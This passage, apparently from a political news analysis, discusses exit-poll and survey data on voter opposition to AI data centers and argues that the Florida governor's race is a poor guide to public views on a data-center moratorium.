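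LeRoy also cites NBC exit polls in which 76 percent of voters said they did not want a data center in their community. Fifty-six percent said AI and data centers were a crucial or major issue in their vote for Congress.

On the same day, Florida elected Donalds, who opposed a statewide moratorium, as governor. His win does not show what Floridians thought of a moratorium, because the election covered many other issues and he had also promised that communities could refuse data centers.

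The University of North Florida's July poll shows that people's choice for governor is a poor guide to their views on data centers. Among registered Republicans, 81 percent planned to vote for Donalds and 52 percent opposed a data center in their area, so at least 33 percent must have held both positions.
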